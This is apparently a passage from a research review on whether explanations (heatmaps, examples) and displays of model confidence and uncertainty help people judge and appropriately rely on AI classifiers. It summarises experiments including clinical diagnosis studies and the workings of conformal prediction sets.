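Participants correctly predicted 60.7% of the outcomes with heatmaps and 55.1% without them, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference. With or without heatmaps, participants did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time, who would have been right 71% of the time because the network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants had no way of knowing this proportion, but their lower accuracy shows that they had learned little.

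Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. A missed animal is hard to explain with a heatmap because the network has found little evidence to highlight. A person can point out that the animal's ears are hidden, but a heatmap can't mark a feature that isn't visible.

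The heatmaps changed what participants noticed. When asked which features mattered to the network, people who had seen heatmaps mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as legs and outlines (83.9% of the features they named, compared with 54.6% in the other group), and mentioned background and colour less often. If poor contrast or lighting causes an error, a heatmap may draw attention away from the cause, although the experiment did not establish that this happened.

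Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, found a larger improvement in predicting mistakes, but also a drawback. Their participants guessed which of two labels a classifier had given a photograph. Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by simulating a learner and picking the training images most likely to lead that learner to the classifier's answer. One group of 66 people also saw four such images and heatmaps of all the pictures, while a control group of 76 saw only the photograph.

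| Result | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Mistakes predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All classifications predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people tended to assume that the classifier would give the same answer as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. A heatmap can give them reason to doubt this. In one photograph of a barn, the heatmap showed that the classifier relied more on the weathervane on top than on the building, which suggested it might answer "flagpole". People need to know what barns and flagpoles look like to work this out. Across the study's conditions, heatmaps helped people predict mistakes in familiar categories, while example images helped more with predicting correct answers in unfamiliar ones. The figures in the table are for heatmaps and examples together.

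The overall improvement also depends on the classifier's unusually high error rate, as it was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 75% of the time, people with explanations would predict 70.2% of its answers, and people without them 72.1%. Explanations raise the total only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 36% of cases. They could still be worth having when missing an error does far more harm than doubting a correct answer, for example when the error is an overlooked melanoma.

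### Why the cause of the error matters

Müller's review helps explain why experiments with heatmaps disagree so much. Of the 47 experiments that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm (one experiment can count towards all three). The pattern across tasks is more useful than these counts, which are a poor guide to the size of any effect because many experiments were small, only about half of all 68 in the review reported statistical tests, and Müller did not exclude weak ones.

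When participants had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers or looking for a bias, heatmaps mostly helped with its wrong predictions, but when they had to judge the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. Müller explains that people checking the AI can treat colour in an odd place as a warning, while people looking for a tumour use the map to decide where to look, which helps if it highlights the tumour and does harm otherwise. A doctor using a lesion classifier is normally judging the image, so heatmaps are likely to help her most when the classifier is right.

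Whether people can spot an error also depends on its cause. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Once participants saw which parts of the photographs it used, their trust fell, as it should have. This error is easy to spot because the snow and the animal are in different parts of the photograph. Colin and colleagues (2022) had people predict a classifier's answers in three experiments. Heatmaps helped when the classifier was biased and when it successfully distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but made no difference when it kept confusing two species of fox. A heatmap shows which pixels were important but not how the network used them, and in the fox experiment the important pixels were presumably on the fox whichever species the classifier chose.

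An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), also in Müller's review, matters more for judging uncertainty. Heatmaps helped people assess a faulty classifier more realistically when it relied on a misleading feature of the images. They did not help when the training images had wrong labels, when the researchers had reset some of the network's weights, or when the images were unlike the training data. In these cases people tended to ignore the heatmaps and judge by the predicted labels. But a model's epistemic uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar images, such as those of the unknown skin diseases in Combalia and colleagues' competition. A heatmap would probably have looked normal on many of those photographs, with the colours centred on the lesion.

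Better heatmaps may not solve this, since performance hardly changed when several experiments in the review distorted the maps or placed the colours on the background. In one experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Adding information about what the network had detected in the coloured areas worked better than a plain heatmap in all six studies that tried it.

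### Heatmaps and unconfident predictions

Few experiments have checked whether people can infer a model's uncertainty from its explanations. In one that did, *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people each classified one handwritten digit with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar training digits or a written reason. The researchers estimated the AI's epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and chose digits for which it was clearly low or high.

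Participants who had an explanation then said whether the AI was very confident or not very confident. They were right for 84.3% of the low-uncertainty images but only 22.2% of the high-uncertainty ones, because they usually answered "very confident" for both. They gave that answer for 77.8% of the high-uncertainty images, only 6.5 percentage points less often than for the low-uncertainty ones, so the explanations barely helped them recognise when the AI was uncertain.

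Müller also reports that people who saw heatmaps agreed more with the AI's unconfident predictions, and less with its confident ones, than people who saw no explanation. Well-calibrated trust would produce the opposite. Rescaling could partly explain this, because it makes the heatmap for an unconfident prediction as vivid as any other. The heatmap for a confident prediction may also colour an unexpected part of the digit, giving people a reason to disagree. The experiment did not test either explanation.

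The heatmap result also needs repeating with more images. Each type of explanation had its own set of eight digits, so the result comes from four digits at each level of uncertainty, and something peculiar to those digits could have caused it. The finding that people recognized uncertainty poorly is better supported, because it covers all three types of explanation and because 454 other people, who judged online reviews with the help of explanations, did almost exactly as badly, at 21.7%.

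### When examples let people check the answer

The most encouraging results come from example-based explanations that people could compare with the case they were judging. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked 33 employees of an American national laboratory to classify leaves from ten species with a classifier's help. For each leaf, participants decided whether to follow the classifier's recommendation and then learned whether it had been right. The classifier was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each round, so participants who always followed it would have scored 74%.

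The explanations showed training examples that the classifier treated as close to the new leaf. An algorithm linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours and followed the links from the new leaf until it reached other species, so participants could see examples of the recommended species and its closest alternatives. Every participant tried two ways of showing the leaves, three ways of arranging them, and a baseline without explanations.

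Photographs helped people judge the model's advice far more than rose charts, which are circular diagrams with one petal for each of 14 measurements such as elongation. In one comparison, good decisions were 1.9 standard deviations higher with photographs. With photographs, people made the right choice almost every time, accepting more right recommendations and rejecting more wrong ones. Rose charts reduced over-reliance but had no clear effect on under-reliance. Photographs helped more even though they represented the model less faithfully, since they contained details the classifier never received, while the rose charts showed the measurements it used.

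The layout of the examples mattered less. With photographs, people made similar decisions whether they saw a grid with one column per species, a tree branching out from the new leaf, or a web of linked leaves. They found the grid the most helpful and often struggled with the web, where they had to search for the leaf they were classifying. With rose charts, they made better decisions using the tree than the grid, perhaps because the tree's links partly made up for the charts being hard to read. The researchers recommend a grid for examples that are easy to read and a tree for those that are not.

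It is unclear how far these results generalize. Few participants could have named the species unaided, and the examples gave them the reference pictures they lacked. A well-chosen page of labelled leaves unrelated to the classifier might have helped as much, but no group received one. Participants also got feedback after every decision, unlike a doctor who has to wait for a biopsy result.

Examples can also mislead. In Cau and colleagues' experiment, the three similar digits were the most persuasive explanation and led people to accept wrong answers. Those digits were only the AI's nearest matches, whereas the leaf explanations also included rival species. If a classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, three neatly written 9s make the answer look right, while a 4 placed beside them would encourage people to compare the two. Neither experiment tested the effect of including rival classes separately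 from other differences.

### Do clinicians see through misleading explanations?

Clinicians know what a diseased lung looks like, so they might be better than online workers at noticing that a heatmap highlights the wrong thing. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

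With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level. With biased predictions it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. This result counts against heatmaps, because systematic bias is the kind of error they reveal best when people look for it. The clinicians, however, were diagnosing patients rather than looking for bias, and Müller's review suggests that in such tasks people use a heatmap more to find evidence for the prediction than to test it.

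An experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019), which Müller also covers, supports the same conclusion. A heatmap always highlights something, even in a normal image. In the experiment, heatmaps made physicians more accurate on images that showed a disease, but on normal images they led them to diagnose diseases that were not there.

More recent evidence from medicine has not changed this conclusion much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates only eight of the studies it reviews, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heatmaps always came last, the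 small second gain could have come from practice.

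## Does showing a model's confidence improve decisions?

People rarely infer a model's uncertainty from a heatmap, so designers often display the model's confidence score. In most experiments, people who see the score follow the model more when the score is high than when it is low. This does not always improve their decisions, and a badly calibrated score can make them worse.

### Better-matched trust without better decisions

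Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed beside each one how many out of ten people with that value earned more than $50,000. This gave participants some of the knowledge a specialist would have. Participants gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

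After 20 practice profiles, participants judged 40 more. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw information from the model, chose between their answer and the model's, and then learned whether each answer was right. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times in ten it would be right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the prediction itself and whether the model's inputs included marital status, which made eight groups of nine people. They chose profiles evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100% and checked that the confidence was calibrated.

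Showing the model's confidence led participants to trust it more when its confidence was high, as intended. Without the confidence display, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, while below 80% the display made little difference. The same pattern appeared when participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

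Showing the model's confidence had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final answers. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to people and the model finding the same profiles hard, as in the earlier worked example of overlapping errors. Participants were less accurate than the model even where it was least confident, so rejecting its uncertain predictions did not help them. Where it was most confident, they usually agreed with it already. If someone disagrees with the model on two of the eight profiles where it is most confident, and the display leads her to switch to its answer both times instead of once, one decision in 40 changes. An effect that small is easy to miss with 36 people in each group.

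Giving participants the person's marital status, which the model lacked, made no difference either. Participants knew they had this advantage, but it was small, since the model was 83% accurate on ordinary profiles without marital status and 84% with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a confidence display helps when people have important information that the model lacks, which is when it should help most.

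In a second experiment, nine other people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute raised or lowered the model's estimate, instead of the confidence score. The bars were calculated with Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Like people who had seen only the prediction, these participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence, and their final answers were no more accurate. They could have judged the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means an uncertain prediction, as with lesion C in the earlier heatmap example. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status, for example, is a sensible reason to predict a high income, but it often had a long bar whether or not the model was confident.

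Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but more recent studies found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, though they had become more confident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another study in which explanations made people accept more recommendations but did not improve their results more than confidence scores alone did.

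### Experiments in which confidence helped

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that showing a model's uncertainty alongside its prediction improved decisions slightly. In the study, 445 people each judged 40 cases from one of three datasets, which covered incomes, credit risks and students' results. Participants saw no AI output, a prediction, or a prediction with its uncertainty. The AI was right about 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction. Adding the uncertainty raised accuracy a little further, but this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging which of their own answers were right, and they took no longer to decide.

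This does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result. Marusich and colleagues had about 150 people in each group, four times as many as Zhang and colleagues, and still barely detected the difference. They then compared several ways of drawing the uncertainty with 600 more people, but no group saw only predictions, so the evidence that showing uncertainty helps comes from the first experiment alone.

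Only seven of the 148 participants who saw the AI's uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction, so the uncertainty display probably helped mainly by getting people to follow a good model more closely.

The researchers attribute the benefit to the quality of their uncertainty estimates. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, recorded the model's probabilities for all of them, and checked these against the right answer with the Brier score:

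B = (1/n) Σᵢ (y − pᵢ)²

Here y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and pᵢ is the probability that copy i of the model gave. The scores were low for cases the model had predicted correctly and high for the others, which Marusich and colleagues take as evidence of good calibration. But an overconfident model would show the same pattern. With two possible outcomes, a correct prediction gives the true outcome a probability above 50%, so the squared difference is below 0.25, and a wrong prediction puts it above 0.25. The experiment is good evidence that this model's uncertainty was useful to people, but it can't show that calibration made it useful.

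A more recent experiment on predicting incomes also favours showing confidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from a model that was right on 32 of 40 cases. People who saw the model's confidence were better at telling when to follow it, even though the researchers had chosen cases so that half of its eight errors came with misleadingly high confidence. Accuracy improved too, but it also improved when participants were told only that the model was right 80% of the time overall. Some of the gain from showing confidence may therefore come from people learning that the model is generally good, rather than from information about particular cases.

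### The model's accuracy matters too

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested models that performed worse than people, about as well, and better. The 135 participants sorted 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They gave an answer, saw the model's advice and answered again. For 69 participants, the advice was a single category highlighted in green. The other 66 saw all the categories the model rated as possible, with darker green for higher confidence.

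| Model's accuracy | Odds of a right final answer with confidence shown | Odds of switching answers with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About the same | no significant change | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With these changes in the odds, someone who would otherwise get 80% of the photographs right would get about 75% right with the weakest model and about 82% with the strongest. Seeing the weakest model's confidence led people to change their answers more often, although this was the model they had most reason to ignore.

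Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the weakest model's scores misled people, because it was also the worst calibrated. They had trained the other two models further on noisy photographs, but not this one, so these images were unlike its training data. The researchers could not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The display also showed the model's second and third choices as well as its confidence. Someone who sees "cat" in dark green and "dog" in a slightly lighter shade has a new answer to consider, which may partly explain why people switched more.

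The accuracy gap between the model and its users also affects how to interpret an improvement in the users' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Lai and Tan in which people had to spot deceptive texts. The AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Extra information about the AI, including explanations, led people to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because most of the advice was right.

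### Few people notice a miscalibrated score

All these experiments showed people confidence scores, but users normally can't check how good such scores are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 126 people a simulated AI to help them decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten photographs without feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

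Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group with calibrated scores, but their behaviour over the next 30 photographs did.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 126 other people, but told them at the start whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. These participants also learned whether each of their first ten answers was right. Now 76% of those with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident one recognised the miscalibration.

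| Result | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, not told | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Misuse, told | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Disuse, not told | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Disuse, told | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy, not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

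Among people who had no warning, an overconfident AI made them more likely to follow wrong advice (misuse), and an underconfident AI made them more likely to reject right advice (disuse). In both cases, the AI improved their accuracy only about half as much as it did with calibrated confidence scores.

The warning about overconfidence brought misuse back down, but disuse rose by seven points and accuracy hardly changed. People should have subtracted about ten points from the AI's confidence scores and otherwise used them as before. But they also trusted its answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as ever. The warning's wording may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so people who took the example literally would have corrected too far.

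People did well with the calibrated scores in this task. On average, they recognised 65.1% of the photographs without help, so a gain of 11.9 points would have brought them to about 77%, better than the AI alone. This may be because the researchers had set the AI's answers in advance, so its mistakes were not necessarily on the photographs that people found hard.

A displayed score can also influence how confident people are in their own answers. In a later experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with it, and the shift persisted when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right weakened the effect. A doctor whose self-confidence rises and falls with the model's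 score loses the independent estimate she needs to decide when to follow the model.

The effect may be small in other tasks. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were surer of their decisions when the system's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference could be because those cases were easier.

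### Trust returns slowly after confident errors

Users who do learn the outcomes may discover that a score is unreliable. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely mainly on the confidence score. After each bet, they learned the result.

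For one group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in a row, starting with question 11, and then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet five cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with seven cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. Another group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, and their bets also fell, but by less. After those five questions, people earned about 4.0 cents per question if they had seen the confident errors, 4.2 cents if they had seen the unconfident correct answers, and 5.2 cents if they had seen neither.

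The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Right judgments after question 40 | Total winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error did not reduce bets significantly. After five errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but still bet about a fifth less. They seem to have relearned how to read the score without regaining the confidence to act on it. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, people bet less on both subjects, though the drop was larger for the subject with the errors.

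The game probably exaggerates how much damage a confident error does. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the AI's normal behaviour as calibrated, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply than calibration requires. Its right answers had confidence between 45% and 85% and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so before the bad stretch every answer above 55% was right. Users then saw five errors with confidence of 70% or more. A calibrated lesion classifier would be wrong on one in ten of its 90% predictions from the start, so its users would have less reason to be shocked by a confident error. But doctors may wait weeks for a biopsy result, so a classifier that has become unreliable could mislead them on many more than five cases.

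### Why exaggerated confidence can help

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that deliberately overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions, even though miscalibrated scores can also mislead people and reduce their trust. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level. They marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same slider, and could then adjust their response. The "AI" advice came from the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

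In a first round, the advice was right about 80% of the time. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing it, depending on the task, and 74% to 77% afterwards. They changed their response after only about half of the advice. The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, and then searched for the change to the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. They considered changes of this form:

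g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)))

A is the AI's original confidence expressed as log-odds, and its sign shows which of the two answers the AI favours. The formula never changes that answer. A larger α makes the adjusted confidence rise faster as the original rises, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, the lowest possible confidence is 73%, and an original confidence of 60% becomes 80%. The best values included a large β, so even low-confidence advice looked fairly confident.

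The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated scores. They repeated the paintings and city tasks with British participants, whose final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence. Most of this gain came from the paintings task, where accuracy was 8.5 points higher and the advice was right 90% of the time. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

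Exaggerating the AI's confidence worked because people were making too little use of advice that was better than their own judgment. Higher confidence scores persuaded more of them to move towards the advice, which usually improved their answers. Li and colleagues' overconfident AI was right only 70% of the time, compared with 65.1% for people working alone, so there was much less to gain from following it more often. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks and found that AI advice improved people's judgments most where the AI's confidence contained the most information that those judgments lacked.

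People may also react too weakly to calibrated probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with rain forecasts (150 participants) and loan decisions (175 participants). It used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. With the parameter value the researchers chose for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. To compensate, they adjusted the calibrated scores to be more extreme. People's actions then followed the model's predictions more closely than with calibrated scores alone, but their ratings of trust did not change.

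Calibration alone made almost no difference to people's actions in that experiment, even though it cut the calibration error of the rain forecasts from 8.9% to 0.8%. This doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and actions, which stays the same if every score is ten points too high. Their measure would have missed the kind of harm that Li and colleagues found. It also can't show whether the prospect theory correction led to better decisions or only more decisive ones.

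Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend using exaggerated scores in practice, and accept that they can mislead people. Their participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the AI was overstating its confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore see no contradiction with their own results. Exaggerated scores would make the AI confidently wrong more often, and in the betting game a few such errors were enough to make people use the AI less.

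## Which way of displaying uncertainty works best?

Experiments have not identified one best way to show a model's uncertainty, though Marusich and colleagues found that showing it can help people more than a prediction alone does. Every format leaves out some of the information, so a format that suits one decision can mislead in another.

### One prediction in six formats

Suppose a model predicts that an apartment will rent for $2,600 a month. The possible rents form a bell curve around that figure, with a standard deviation of $250. The owner needs at least $2,400 to cover her costs.

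| Format | What the owner sees | What she can work out | Misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 79% chance of at least $2,400 | How safe that target is | Assuming that $2,500 is about as safe |
| Ordered category | Two question marks out of three | Whether this prediction is shakier than others | Reading two marks as twice the uncertainty of one |
| Interval | 90% range of $2,190 to $3,010 | Which rents would be surprising | Treating all rents in the range as equally likely |
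| Full distribution | A curve with its peak at $2,600 | The chance of reaching any target | Looking only at the peak |
| Dots | 20 dots, four of them below $2,400 | The chance of reaching any target, by counting | Taking the dots for 20 real apartments |
| Set of answers | "$2,000 to $2,500 or $2,500 to $3,000" | Which price bands remain plausible | Treating the two bands as equally likely |

The percentage gives the owner exactly what she needs, but only for $2,400. If her costs rise by $100, the chance of covering them drops to 66%, which she can't work out from the 79%. The curve covers every target, but she has to judge areas by eye. With the dots, she can count instead. Each dot stands for 5% of the possible outcomes, so four dots below $2,400 mean a chance of about 20% that the rent falls short (the exact figure is 21%). The set doesn't show that the upper band, with a probability of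 60%, is much more likely than the lower one, at 34%.

*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which even researchers misread intervals. Dots have a better record. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used arrival forecasts to decide when to catch a bus. People improved with practice with every display, and their decisions were most consistent when they used dots.

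### Question marks against probability curves

Zhao and colleagues compared showing uncertainty as an ordered category with showing it as a full distribution. Online workers played the role of a graduate admissions officer and predicted each applicant's percentile rank in the pool from test scores, grades, a recommendation and research experience. They could then use a regression model's prediction or their own. Sometimes they saw only the model's prediction, and at other times they also saw either a violin plot, which is a mirrored probability curve, or a row of question marks, with more marks for higher uncertainty.

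Fifty people judged six applicants, three with low model uncertainty and three with high. Another 27 people then did the same with different applicants.

| Share of predictions taken from the model | Prediction only | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, first group | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty, second group | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty, first group | 58% | 53% | 52% |
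| High uncertainty, second group | 38% | 44% | 30% |

Showing uncertainty made people in both groups follow the model more when uncertainty was low, but the two displays together had no significant effect when it was high. The question marks did better than the violin plot in all four rows, because people who saw them followed the model more when uncertainty was low and less when it was high. However, two of those differences are only one percentage point, and each of the two larger ones was statistically significant in one group but not the other.

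Question marks may work better because the designer has already sorted the predictions into more and less certain ones. With a violin plot, people have to remember how wide the earlier shapes were. Participants also cited the model's uncertainty more often as a reason for their choice when they saw question marks. But the experiment tested only one design of each kind and left out dots, so it can't show that ordered categories are better than distributions in general.

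Neither display made the final predictions significantly more accurate than the model's prediction alone. Even for the high-uncertainty applicants, people's average error was 4.5 to 5 percentile points lower when they saw the model's prediction than when they saw only the applicant's details. Someone who ignored the uncertain predictions completely would probably have done worse, which is a reason to doubt Zhao and colleagues' assumption that rejecting an uncertain prediction is the right response.

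Participants' opinions contradicted their behaviour, as in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. They rated the model higher on several trust questions when they saw the violin plot than when they saw the question marks.

### Do people use the shape and spread of a curve?

McGrath and colleagues tested whether people respond to the details of a probability curve. Their 190 participants, half of them online workers and half mainly students and researchers, estimated the rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then saw a model's predictions and estimated again. One group saw only the predictions. The other groups also saw probability curves. For one group, these were narrow bell curves with a standard deviation of $80. For the rest, they were wide bell curves, lopsided curves or curves with two peaks, all with a standard deviation of $250.

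On average, people who saw any of the curves ended up $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none. This is odd for the wide curve, which should have given them less reason to follow the model, and even more so for the one with two peaks. The researchers give the example of a used car that will sell for either $17,000 or $23,000. It will almost certainly not sell for the average price of $20,000. The two-peaked rent curves also had very little probability near the marked average, yet people who saw them finished closer to that average than people with no curve, possibly because a curve of any shape makes a prediction look more scientific.

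The evidence for this effect is mixed. The $49 difference was statistically significant, but the five groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved their estimates after seeing the prediction. The researchers also drew the curves by hand and never revealed the true rents, so the experiment measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy.

Expertise made some difference. The 69 participants who had lived in the area started closer to the model's prediction and changed their estimates less, but ended up about as close to it as everyone else. The 52 with a strong background in machine learning changed their estimates most when they saw the narrow bell curve, and about as much with the other curves as with no curve. The remaining 138 showed no clear pattern. This suggests that people need some training to take account of a curve's width, although only nine of the 52 saw the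 narrow curve.

### Decimals against traffic lights

An ordered category can mislead if its boundaries are in the wrong places. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. Half the participants saw a decimal score beside each reply and half saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the AI's first choice was wrong and its second choice was right.

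| Scores of the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow, red | 51 of 53 people | 43 of 51 people |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 people | 45 of 51 people |

The traffic lights did harm with the first of these emails, where the right reply had a red light that may have put people off. They helped with the second, where both replies had yellow lights, so people had to compare the replies on their merits. People who saw decimals could just pick the reply with the higher number.

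That explanation rests on one email of each kind. The traffic-light group also did worse on a third email, where the AI's first choice was right, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why. The lights did not make the work feel easier either. People rated the task load at 32 out of 100 with lights and 27 with decimals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How conformal prediction builds a set of answers

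A classifier can also give its user a list of the answers that remain plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the list so that it contains the right answer at a rate the developer sets in advance. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the basic procedure. The developer picks an error rate α and runs the classifier on n labelled cases that it did not see in training. Each case gets a score:

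s = 1 − p

Here p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that it favoured something else. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k as the threshold q:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

For example, nine held-out lesions might have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.92. For an error rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The set for a new lesion therefore includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For an error rate of 10%, k is 9, and the cutoff drops to 8%.

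| New lesion | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Set with 20% error rate | Set with 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 87% | 12% | 1% | melanoma | melanoma, mole |
| E | 65% | 33% | 2% | melanoma, mole | melanoma, mole |
| F | 33% | 65% | 2% | melanoma, mole | melanoma, mole |

If a new lesion comes from the same population as the nine others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The set contains the right diagnosis whenever that score is one of the lowest eight, which happens 80% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

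This property, called the coverage guarantee, holds on average over many lesions. It doesn't guarantee an 80% chance that the set for lesion E contains the right diagnosis. Coverage could be 95% for easy lesions and 50% for hard ones, where a doctor is most likely to need help.

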